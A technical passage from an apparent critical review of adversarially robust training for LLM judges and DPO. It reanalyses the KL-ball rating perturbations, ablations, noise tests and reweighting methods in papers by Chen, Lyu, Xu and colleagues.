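where $H(p') = -p'\ln p' - (1-p')\ln(1-p')$ is the entropy, a measure of how divided the raters are. The second derivative with respect to $p'$ is $1/(p'(1-p'))$, which is always positive, so the curve bends upwards and its highest point lies at one end of the interval. As the prediction $q$ rises from $a$ to $b$, the divergence at $b$ falls and the divergence at $a$ rises. The best prediction $q^*$ makes them equal. Setting $D(a\|q^*) = D(b\|q^*)$ and solving gives

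$$\ln\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{H(a) - H(b)}{b-a}.$$

The right-hand side of this formula is the average log-odds over the permitted interval, because the slope of $-H$ at any share is that share's log-odds. Log-odds climb steeply near 100%, so when most raters chose the first label, the upper end of the interval affects the average more than the lower end does.

In the following table, the first two numerical columns give the exact solution for the KL term at two radii. For comparison, one of the last two columns uses cross-entropy instead of KL divergence, and the other uses ordinary label smoothing with no adversary, moving 13.3% of the probability to an even split.

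| Observed split | KL, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | KL, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Cross-entropy, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| 80 / 20 | 80.1% | 82.7% | 62.3% | 76.0% |
| 60 / 40 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

One might expect protection against the worst case to make the judge more cautious. It does so for the unanimous item, but for the split items the exact solution is slightly more confident than the raters. With the 80/20 item, the adversary can go up to 97.7% or down to 62.3%. A judge that stayed at 80% would suffer a divergence of 0.145 at the top and only 0.083 at the bottom, so it does better by moving up. (Adding the cross-entropy term on the majority label with $\alpha = 0.8$ leaves all three answers at $\epsilon = 0.25$ unchanged. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ it does matter, and the 80/20 item rises to 81.2%.)

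The cross-entropy column shows how much the choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence matters here, though it makes no difference in ordinary training. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the ratings, which is constant only while the shares are fixed. An adversary that changes the shares also changes the entropy, so under cross-entropy it can raise the loss by making the raters look more divided. The judge's worst-case loss is then lowest when it predicts the lower end of the interval, or an even split if the interval includes one. A developer who used cross-entropy in place of KL divergence, thinking them equivalent, would get a prediction of 62% instead of 83% for the same item.

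The paper's search can also move towards the wrong end of the permitted range. Li and Qiu's warning about several peaks applies here, since there are two, one at each end. Suppose the judge predicts 81% for the 80/20 item at a radius of 0.25. The divergence is largest at the upper end, where it is 0.134. But the search starts at 80%, just below the prediction, so it moves down towards the lower end, where the divergence is 0.095. More steps would not fix this. With two labels, it would be easier to compute the divergence at both ends and take the larger. With three or more labels, the permitted set has a curved boundary instead of two ends, and there is no equally short formula.

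### Unanimous items and label smoothing

The exact objective has its clearest effect on items with unanimous ratings, which are common with five raters per item. For these items, the upper end of the interval is 100%, where the entropy is zero, so the formula reduces to $H(a)/(1-a)$. For small radii, the best judge gives the label nobody chose a probability close to $\epsilon/(\sqrt{2}\,e)$, or about a quarter of the radius.

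This closely resembles label smoothing, which replaces each observed distribution $p$ over $K$ labels by

$$(1-s)\,p + \frac{s}{K}$$

for a fixed amount $s$. A judge trained on smoothed labels never has a reason to predict 100%. For a unanimous item with two labels, the exact adversary at $\epsilon = 0.05$ has the same effect as smoothing with $s = 0.026$, and at $\epsilon = 0.25$ the same effect as $s = 0.133$. Smoothing costs almost nothing to compute, whereas the adversary needs five steps and five projections for every item.

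When raters are divided, label smoothing moves every split towards 50/50. But at $\epsilon = 0.25$, the exact adversary lowers the predicted majority share only when the majority is above about 89%, and raises it slightly for smaller majorities.

Neither method accounts for how many people rated the item. If every possible population share were equally likely beforehand, the average share would be 86% after five unanimous ratings and 67% after a single rating. A radius of 0.25 gives 93.3% in both cases.

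Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, used another kind of smoothing for labels that have no natural order. They mixed each item's observed shares with the overall shares in the training data and used held-out ratings to choose how much to mix. If 70% of all the labels in a dataset were "acceptable", a unanimous "unacceptable" would move towards 70/30 in favour of "acceptable" instead of towards an even split. This treats unusual ratings as partly due to chance, which is often a better guess than the worst case, but it would be wrong for an item that really is unusual.

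However, although the objective resembles label smoothing, the search as printed does not smooth the label. The search starts at 100/0, where the derivative for the label nobody chose contains $\ln 0$, which is minus infinity. The ascent therefore pushes that label's share below zero, and the projection returns the target to 100/0. This happens at every step, so the judge trains on the original unanimous label, and nothing stops it from becoming ever more certain.

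The same thing happens to any rating that no one gave. If five raters gave a summary only 4s and 5s, the search can shift probability between 4 and 5 but can't move any to 3. An exact adversary probably would move some to 3, because a judge trained on such data is likely to give 3 very little probability, which the KL divergence penalizes heavily.

Chen and colleagues' code may differ from the printed search. A computer cannot take a step of infinite length, so any implementation needs a workaround, and the preprint's appendices do not describe one. If the code replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, the search can leave the corner whenever the judge gives the missing label an even smaller probability. Starting from a random point inside the set would also let the search escape. The reported results give some reason to suspect such a difference. An item with only one human label is always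 unanimous, so the printed search should have no effect on it, yet the reported gain from the adversary is largest on MT-Bench, the dataset in which some items have just one label.

### Ratings that have an order

Three of the four datasets use categories such as "entailment" or "tie", but the fourth, SummEval, uses ratings from 1 to 5. KL divergence ignores how far apart these ratings are. Suppose every rater gives a summary a 4. One judge puts 70% probability on 4 and 30% on 5, and another puts 70% on 4 and 30% on 1. Both have a divergence of 0.357, although the first judge's ratings are much closer to the raters'.

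Lyu and colleagues avoid this by training on the ranked probability score when the ratings have an order. This score takes the difference between the predicted and actual shares of ratings at or below each point on the scale, and adds up the squares of those differences. The first judge scores 0.09 and the second 0.27, where lower is better. Their method freezes the judge's parameters and learns a small correction to its internal representation at one layer. Their reimplementation of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning matched the human distributions more closely, but it had to train about 88 times as many parameters.

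Like the loss, the perturbation set ignores the order of the ratings. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 5 to 4 counts as a distance of 0.14, the same as moving them from 5 to 1. A second panel of five raters would be far more likely to differ from the first by a shift from 5 to 4, so much of the set consists of changes that sampling error would rarely cause. Replacing the Euclidean distance with one based on cumulative shares would make the move from 5 to 1 twice as long as the move from 5 to 4, and would limit the adversary to a more plausible range of mistakes.

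## What the rating-perturbation experiments found

Chen and colleagues report that judges match human ratings more closely when trained with the adversary than without it. They tested this on four datasets, in which the number of ratings per item varies widely.

| Dataset | What people rated | Possible labels | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 5 | 10,000 |
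| MNLI | The same, with a broader range of texts | 3 | 5 | 10,000 |
| SummEval | News summaries, on four criteria | 5 | 3 experts and 5 crowd workers | 5,104 |
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3, including a tie | At least 1 | Pairs of answers by six models to 80 questions |

They trained both judges, Qwen and Llama, on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The two baselines are the same model without fine-tuning and the same model fine-tuned on the majority label alone.

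Untrained judges were far from the human ratings. Before training, Qwen's average KL divergence ranged from 1.77 on MNLI to 4.94 on SummEval. Training on the majority label reduced it to between 0.72 and 0.83 across the four datasets, and the full method reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.68. The full method also had a much lower divergence than untrained GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence that it is better at picking the preferred answer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68.5% of the time despite a divergence of 2.48, while the two trained judges agreed only 63.6% of the time with divergences of 0.68 and 0.72. GPT-4o's high divergence there probably comes from overconfidence in its wrong answers.

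### What the adversary adds

The full method differs from the majority-label baseline by training on the raters' shares and using an adversary. To separate the effects of these two changes, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on MNLI and SummEval, removing one component at a time. The table gives KL divergences, followed by accuracy without and with the adversary.

| Judge and dataset | Majority label only | Shares, no adversary | Shares and adversary | Accuracy, without / with adversary |
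|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MNLI | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 89.0% / 89.0% |
| Qwen, SummEval | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 46.6% / 46.6% |
| Llama, MNLI | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 89.6% / 89.2% |
| Llama, SummEval | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 45.9% / 47.8% |

On MNLI, nearly all of the improvement comes from training on the shares. The adversary accounts for 0.02 of Qwen's total reduction of 0.51 in divergence there, and for 0.12 of 0.22 on SummEval. Llama's judge trained on the shares without an adversary has a slightly higher divergence on SummEval than the one trained on majority labels, even though only the first was trained to reduce that divergence. Overfitting, which the adversary is meant to prevent, may have occurred with about 4,000 training items, but the difference is only 0.03 and could also be chance.

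The adversary had no consistent effect on accuracy. Llama gained 1.9 points on SummEval, or about 19 of the 1,021 test items, and lost 0.4 points on MNLI, or 8 of 2,000 items. So the adversary mostly changes the judge's confidence and rarely changes which label it scores highest.

The ablation's largest gains are hard to interpret because they are on SummEval, whose crowd ratings are poor. Lyu and colleagues found that in 807 of its 1,600 records, the five crowd ratings are identical copies. The crowd's average ratings also barely correlate with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07). If Chen and colleagues pooled all eight crowd and expert ratings, a single crowd opinion copied five times could make up 62.5% of an item's distribution. A method that stops a judge from trusting such ratings too much might well help, but it may help less with ratings from eight independent people.

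Even a perfect judge would have a divergence above zero, because the observed shares come from a limited number of ratings. If a population splits 80/20 and five people rate each item, a judge that predicts exactly 80/20 has an expected divergence of 0.12 from the observed shares. With one rater per item, it would be 0.50. Part of the 0.23 on MNLI is therefore sampling error in the test ratings, which no training could remove, so the gain of 0.02 may be a larger fraction of the avoidable error than it seems.

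### How much results vary between runs

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the ablation allows a rough estimate of the noise. One version keeps the adversary and drops the KL term, which leaves only the cross-entropy on the majority label. The adversary cannot change that label, so according to the printed formula this version is the same as the majority-label baseline. Yet the results differ:

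| Judge and dataset | Majority-label baseline | Adversary without the KL term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MNLI | 0.74 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Qwen, SummEval | 0.74 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Llama, MNLI | 0.66 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Llama, SummEval | 0.59 | 0.65 | +0.06 |

If these differences are due to chance, the standard deviation is about 0.026 for a single run and about 0.037 for the difference between two runs. These are rough estimates from four pairs, and the single-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.075. Qwen's gain of 0.02 from the adversary on MNLI is only about half the standard deviation for a difference, so chance could easily explain it. Llama's gain of 0.06 is 1.6 standard deviations, and the two gains on SummEval are about three each. The four gains average 0.078, about four times the standard error of that average, so the adversary probably does lower the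 divergence, at least on SummEval.

Two other comparisons give conflicting evidence about how much results vary between runs. On MT-Bench, the Qwen judge trained on majority labels scored 0.833 and the one trained on shares without an adversary scored 0.831. These objectives are nearly the same when most items have only one label or unanimous labels, so the small difference suggests that runs vary less than the estimate above. But the Qwen results for MNLI without added noise differ between two tables: 0.23 and 0.243 with the adversary, and 0.25 and 0.271 without it. The runs or the settings may have differed.

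Another possibility is that the code perturbs something the printed formula holds fixed. For example, if the code recomputed the majority label from the perturbed shares, the adversary could flip the label of a closely divided item. The difference of 0.06 would then be partly a real effect.

### What the radius sweep shows

To choose the radius $\epsilon$, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on all four datasets with six values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.25 and six values of $\alpha$, the weight on the KL term. Training without an adversary was usually the worst option. Larger radii generally gave lower divergences, but each increase helped less than the one before, most visibly on MNLI. The divergence fell as $\alpha$ increased to about 0.8 and rose at higher values of $\alpha$.

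The chosen radius, 0.25, was the largest tried, so the sweep cannot show whether it is the best or whether a larger radius would reduce the divergence further. The sweep also gives no evidence of how much harm too large a radius might do, because it never reaches one.

The levelling off on MNLI is hard to distinguish from noise. In the robustness test described below, the adversary's gain at the full radius is 0.028 on MNLI, so each of the five increases in radius adds less than 0.006 on average, about a fifth of the estimated standard deviation of a single run. On SummEval and MT-Bench, where the total gains are 0.114 and 0.156, each increase adds about 0.02 to 0.03, and a few repeated runs would be enough to measure the trend. The results at $\alpha = 0$ could provide a direct measure of the noise, because the loss then contains no KL term and the radius should make no difference to the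 curves.

A larger radius also may not produce a larger perturbation. In the previous section's worked example, radii of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 all gave the same target. If that is common, the curves would flatten even if larger perturbations were still useful.

The preprint also describes a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the researchers seem to have chosen $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ on the test data. This favours adversarial training, which was tested at five radii for each $\alpha$, while training without the adversary was tested once. With a standard deviation of 0.026 per run, the best of five equally good radii would, by chance, score about 0.03 above their average on a single dataset. Choosing one radius for all four datasets would reduce this advantage to about 0.015, which is too small to explain the gains on SummEval and MT-Bench but larger than the entire gain of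 0.010 on SNLI.

### Random noise in the test ratings

Chen and colleagues present a separate test of the Qwen judges as evidence of robustness. They added random perturbations of size $\delta$ to the test-set ratings but kept the raters and items the same. The judge trained with the adversary, using $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, had the lowest divergence on every dataset at every noise level. They take this as a sign that it aligns with every plausible distribution in the perturbation set.

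But a robust judge should deteriorate less as the noise increases. The first two numerical columns of this table give the advantage of training on shares with the adversary over training on shares without it, at both ends of the noise range. The last three show how much each judge's divergence rose between $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.25$.

| Dataset | Advantage, $\delta = 0$ | Advantage, $\delta = 0.25$ | Rise, majority label only | Rise, shares without adversary | Rise, shares with adversary |
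|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| MNLI | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| SummEval | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| MT-Bench | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

The judge trained with the adversary starts with a lower divergence but deteriorates at almost the same rate as the others. On MNLI and SNLI, it deteriorates slightly more than the judge trained on majority labels, which had no protection.

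This result follows almost entirely from the way KL divergence works. (The derivation here is not in the preprint.) Take two judges with predictions $q$ and $s$, and let $p'$ be the perturbed ratings. The difference between their divergences is

$$D(p' \,\|\, q) - D(p' \,\|\, s) = \sum_k p'_k \ln\frac{s_k}{q_k}.$$

The term $\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$ appears in both divergences and cancels in their difference. The remaining terms are linear in $p'$, so zero-mean noise of any size does not change the expected difference between the judges.

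For example, suppose the raters split 80/20, one judge predicts 95/5 and another predicts 85/15. Their divergences are 0.140 and 0.009. If noise then turns the ratings into 90/10 or 70/30 with equal probability, the average divergences become 0.172 and 0.041. Both rise by 0.032, even though the second judge is much closer to the original ratings, so the gap stays at 0.131. Noise of this kind would raise any judge's divergence by the same amount, with or without adversarial training.

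On a unanimous item, noise can only lower the majority share from 100%, so it cannot average to zero. This slightly favours the less confident judge, which may be why the advantage on SummEval grows by 0.009.

The test could have measured robustness if the researchers had searched for the perturbation of the test ratings that was worst for each judge. The worst case depends on the judge's own errors, so it would not cancel out. This search would have shown whether training reduced the quantity that the min-max formula minimizes. Neither this search nor random noise could show whether that reduction helps when different people do the rating.

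The same formula makes the results without added noise more informative. If the raters are a random sample of the population, the sampling error in the ratings of test items also averages zero around the true shares. The difference between two judges' average divergences is then an unbiased estimate of the difference in how well they match the whole population, even though five raters measure each item imprecisely. The advantage of 0.114 on SummEval at $\delta = 0$ is therefore evidence for the claim that the adversary reduces overfitting to a few raters, apart from the problem with the crowd ratings.

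### Cheaper explanations for the gain

Even if the gain is real, simpler methods might produce it. Chen and colleagues do not compare the adversary with label smoothing or temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-probabilities by a constant after training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A constant above one makes every prediction less confident without changing which label is most likely.

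A judge can substantially reduce its divergence from human ratings just by being less confident. Suppose each item has three possible labels and one human rating, and the judge's preferred label matches that rating 63% of the time, roughly the accuracy on MT-Bench. If the judge always assigns its preferred label a probability of 85% and splits the remainder evenly, its average divergence is 1.06. If it assigns 63% instead, the average falls to 0.92. This improvement of 0.145 requires no change in the judge's choices and is close to the adversary's gain of 0.156 on MT-Bench.

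Label smoothing is an especially important comparison for MT-Bench because its human ratings are so sparse, and an exact adversary treats unanimous labels much as smoothing does. If both methods gave the same divergence, there would be no reason to spend the extra compute on the adversary. If the adversary did better than smoothing on items where raters disagree, that would support the idea that the direction of the perturbation matters.

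The third missing control is repeated runs with different random seeds, which matter for SNLI and MNLI given the noise estimates above. In the abstract of the conference version, Chen and colleagues claim "strong robustness" but mention none of the three controls. An abstract might not list them, but this one gives no reason to revise the assessment of the preprint's results.

### Matching rating distributions without an adversary

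Other researchers have trained or calibrated judges to match a distribution without perturbing the ratings. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrate judges to the preference distribution of a target population. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* calibrates the whole pattern of a judge's repeated verdicts on the same item, because a majority vote doesn't distinguish a narrow split from a strong consensus.

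The most useful comparison comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose method, Human-Residual Steering, appeared in October 2026. Instead of fine-tuning the judge, it corrects the judge's internal representation $h(x)$ of an item, a list of several thousand numbers. To find out what sort of correction is needed, the researchers first used the human ratings of each training item to compute a small change to $h(x)$ that makes the judge reproduce those ratings. These changes turned out to lie mostly along a few shared directions. The method keeps a small number of directions, usually eight, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and trains a linear function $a(x)$ to predict how far to move along each:

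$$h'(x) = h(x) + V a(x).$$

Training also adjusts the directions, and a final step rescales the correction on held-out data. At test time, the judge needs no human ratings for the new item.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of ratings with Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the results over three seeds. They also reimplemented the method of Chen and colleagues, including the five-step adversary with a radius of 0.25. Their main measure is Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the average KL divergence of the human and predicted distributions from their midpoint. It is zero for a perfect match and at most 0.83. The second column of results is for ChaosNLI, where the judges were trained on items with five raters each and tested on items with 100.

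| Method | Mean over 14 sets | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Temperature scaling of the untrained judge | 0.476 | 0.220 |
| Dirichlet calibration of the untrained judge | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.198 |
| Fine-tuning with the adversary | 0.338 | 0.184 |

Fine-tuning with the adversary was the most accurate method overall and beat Human-Residual Steering on 13 of the 14 sets. But most of the improvement did not require the adversary. Dirichlet calibration, which only applies a small learned transformation to the judge's output probabilities, achieved 83% of the average reduction. On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling alone, which fits a single number, achieved 81%.

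The fine-tuned judge was also better at ranking items. Over the 11 sets with ordered ratings, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.630 with the mean human ratings in one seed, against 0.579 for Human-Residual Steering and 0.449 for the untrained judge. Fine-tuning therefore does more than correct overconfidence. These results don't show that the adversary helps, because Lyu and colleagues trained with it in every fine-tuning result they report for these 14 sets. The advantage over Human-Residual Steering could come just as easily from training far more parameters.

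ChaosNLI would be a good dataset for settling this, because it has precise test ratings and sparse training ratings, which is the situation the adversary is supposed to handle. It would only require training two more versions of the same judge, one with a radius of zero and one with label smoothing. With the data splits fixed, the fine-tuned judge's distance on ChaosNLI had a standard deviation of 0.008 over three seeds, so a few runs would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02.

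The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice between these two methods. When Lyu and colleagues trained Human-Residual Steering with the ranked probability score instead of cross-entropy, the mean distance on the 11 ordered sets fell from 0.389 to 0.370, and every set improved. Measured by the ranked probability score, the average gain was only 0.002. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. By KL divergence, in one seed, Dirichlet calibration beat Human-Residual Steering on 8 of the 14 sets, but it lost on 12 of the 14 by Jensen-Shannon distance.

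One might expect protection against overfitting to be most useful when training data is scarce. Lyu and colleagues trained the methods on just 100 items in three settings and scored them against individual ratings, where lower is better. Fine-tuning with the adversary came last of the three trained methods in two settings and second in the other:

| Training data | Dirichlet calibration | Human-Residual Steering | Fine-tuning with the adversary |
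|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (chatbot answers), 100 items | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval coherence, 100 items | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent (sentiment), 100 items | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| DynaSent, 1,000 items | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

These results suggest that the adversary is no substitute for more data, since fine-tuning clearly led on DynaSent only with 1,000 items. They do not contradict the argument for perturbing ratings, because that argument is about having few raters per item, which is a different problem from having few items.

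Lyu and colleagues also trained judges on one set of ratings and tested them on another without further training, using seven sets with five-point scales. Averaged over all the combinations, Dirichlet calibration scored 0.732, fine-tuning with the adversary 0.786 and Human-Residual Steering 0.850 (lower is better). When trained and tested on the same set, fine-tuning had been the best of the three, at 0.450, and Dirichlet calibration the worst, at 0.489. Many of the cross-set combinations change both the items and the rating criteria, a far larger change than the adversary's perturbations of individual ratings.

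## Training against the worst reweighting of preference data

An adversary can act on the whole dataset by giving some comparisons more weight or shifting the comparisons themselves, instead of altering each item's ratings separately. Researchers have mostly tried this on chatbots trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The results are still relevant to learned judges because DPO implicitly trains a reward model.

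### The reward model inside DPO

Without DPO, a developer fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ and then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward while staying close to its starting point. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the chatbot gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability before training. The chatbot maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. This problem has an exact solution,

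$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the chatbot on the recorded choices directly. The score of a response is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, and comparing two scores predicts which response is preferred.

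With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting an 80/20 split requires a difference of $\ln 4 / 0.1 = 13.9$ between the two logarithms. Training must therefore multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about a million. For a 200-token response, this requires raising the probability of each token by only 7%.

An implicit reward model may generalise differently from an explicit one. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) argue that implicit reward models can overfit the preferences in their training data and fail on new types of prompt.

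### Moving the comparisons

Xu and colleagues turned the min-max problem for DPO into two ordinary training losses, one for Wasserstein distance and one for KL divergence. Neither requires a step-by-step search for the worst case.

In the Wasserstein version, the adversary may move every comparison $z_i$, as long as the root-mean-square distance moved is at most $\rho$. For small moves, shifting $z_i$ by $d_i$ raises its loss by about $\nabla_z L(\theta; z_i) \cdot d_i$. The adversary does best by moving each comparison along its gradient, and by moving those with steeper gradients further. The worst-case loss is then approximately

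$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(\theta; z_i) + \rho \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big\|\nabla_z L(\theta; z_i)\big\|^2}.$$

Suppose three comparisons have gradients of length 1, 2 and 3, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The root-mean-square gradient is 2.16, so the adversary moves the comparisons by 0.046, 0.093 and 0.139 and raises the average loss by 0.216. If it had to move each one by exactly 0.1, it would raise the average loss by only 0.200.

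Minimising this loss favours a judge whose predictions change little when the data changes slightly. But the theorem behind the approximation assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the dataset size $N$ grows. That suits sampling error, which shrinks at the same rate, but a preference shift doesn't shrink when the developer collects more old data. The formula also treats the data as continuous, so text must be represented in a continuous form, such as word embeddings.

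### Reweighting the comparisons

In the KL version, the adversary leaves the comparisons alone and chooses their weights $w_i$. Attaching a price $\tau$ to each unit of KL divergence from equal weights, it maximises

$$\sum_i w_i L_i - \tau \sum_i w_i \ln (N w_i)$$

with the weights summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative $L_i - \tau(\ln(N w_i) + 1)$ is the same for every comparison, which gives

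$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

A smaller temperature $\tau$ penalizes extreme reweighting less, which makes the adversary stronger. The next table shows this effect for three comparisons in which the judge gave the recorded choice a probability of 55%, 50% and 45%, with losses of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.80. The last column gives the KL divergence from equal weights, which cannot exceed $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ here.

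| Temperature $\tau$ | Weight at loss 0.60 | Weight at loss 0.69 | Weight at loss 0.80 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 33.1% | 36.8% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 23.5% | 67.4% | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 87.7% | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.10 |

At the temperatures Xu and colleagues used, even modest differences in loss produce very unequal weights. They fix the temperature instead of the radius, so the radius changes during training. At the start, the chatbot is identical to its reference model, so every loss is $\ln 2$ and the weights are equal. The adversary becomes stronger as the losses spread out.

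This adversary cannot distinguish a comparison that the judge has yet to learn from one in which the rater was careless or in the minority. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs on which people split 80/20, with one recorded choice per pair. As the judge learns to favour the majority's choice, the minority's choices acquire higher losses and more weight. The two sides balance at a prediction $q$ that satisfies

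$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau} \ln 4.$$

This derivation is not in the paper, and it assumes that each training step holds the weights fixed. Ordinary training would give 80%. A temperature of 1 gives 66.7%, 0.1 gives 53.1% and 0.05 gives 51.6%. At $\tau = 0.1$, the difference in log-probability that DPO needs falls by a factor of 11, so the adversary also limits how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point.

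### Tests with simulated raters

Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on a preference shift they could control exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write text in the style of a dataset of emotional messages, and trained a second GPT-2 to score text for five emotions. Simulated raters chose between two completions according to the reward

$$r_\alpha = \alpha \cdot \text{anger} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{fear}.$$

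The training choices came from raters with $\alpha = 0.1$, who cared mostly about fear, and the test varied $\alpha$ to favour anger. A second version multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the raters moved towards anger. Xu and colleagues describe both robust versions of DPO as stable over the whole range of $\alpha$. Sahu and Wells ran the same comparison on 64 held-out prompts and called the improvement over DPO modest.

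With the additive reward, the average score of any model's text changes linearly with $\alpha$, from its fear score to its anger score. A flat line therefore means only that the text scores about equally on both. A model that had learned neither preference could also produce a flat line, at a lower score.

Reweighting can also imitate the simulated shift easily. Both emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two completions differ by at most 1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula raters choose the one with the higher reward at most 73% of the time. Suppose one completion scores 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for fear, and another has the scores reversed. Raters with $\alpha = 0.1$ choose the angrier one 35% of the time, and raters with $\alpha = 0.9$ choose it 65% of the time. The training data therefore already contains many choices that the new raters would make, and the adversary only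 has to give those choices more weight. A real change of raters may introduce opinions that hardly anyone in the old dataset held.

The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on choices that followed an equal mixture of two objectives. They repeated this for three pairs of objectives, then scored each chatbot on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. Depending on the pair, three to five of these measures were not used directly in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs.

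They therefore also beat DPO on the objectives it was trained for, and protection against a shift would not explain that. DPO may simply have overfitted during its four passes through the data. The unseen objectives also may not differ much from the seen ones, since ArmoRM produces all the scores, and a response that scores highly for correctness will often score highly for helpfulness too.

### What a stronger adversary did on standard benchmarks

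In the third experiment, the chatbot wrote ten responses to each prompt and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Xu and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. The table shows the three on which scores changed most: instruction following (IFEval), competition mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning about short stories (MUSR).

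| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1B, KL, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 1B, KL, $\tau = 0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1B, Wasserstein, $\rho = 0.005$ | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1B, Wasserstein, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3B, KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
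| 3B, Wasserstein, $\rho = 0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8B, KL, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 8B, KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

For the 1B model, instruction following improved each time the adversary became stronger, under both methods. For the 8B model, it was 0.03 lower with the stronger of the two adversaries, although both scores were well above DPO's. Further pessimism may start to hurt at this point, but the evidence comes from two settings without repeated runs, and the mathematics score rose with the stronger adversary. Multistep reasoning got worse with a smaller temperature in both models. Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version on the 8B model because of the computation it requires.

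The mathematics scores suggest another explanation for the gains. After DPO, the 8B model scored 0.03, below the 1B model's 0.08. A larger model should not be worse at mathematics, so DPO probably damaged the 8B model's mathematical ability, or at least its habit of giving answers in the expected format. An adversary that keeps the chatbot near its starting point would prevent some of that damage without making the chatbot more robust to new preferences. Scores from before DPO would help separate these explanations, but the results table omits them.

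None of these benchmarks measures human preference. IFEval, for example, checks whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The training choices in all three experiments also came from models rather than people. The results are therefore evidence about robust training as a method, but they provide little evidence about how well an implicit judge would predict the choices of new human raters.

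### Robust training of an explicit reward model

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* applies the same idea to a separate reward model. At each training step, the comparisons in a small batch start with equal weights, and the adversary can move at most a fraction $\rho$ of the total weight, which is a limit on total variation distance. The adversary raises the loss most by moving weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest loss.

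In a batch of 16, each comparison starts with 6.25% of the weight. At $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary removes the three easiest comparisons, slightly reduces the weight of the fourth, and raises the hardest to 26.25%. At $\rho = 0.4$, the hardest has 46.25%, and beyond 0.94 the reward model learns from that comparison alone.

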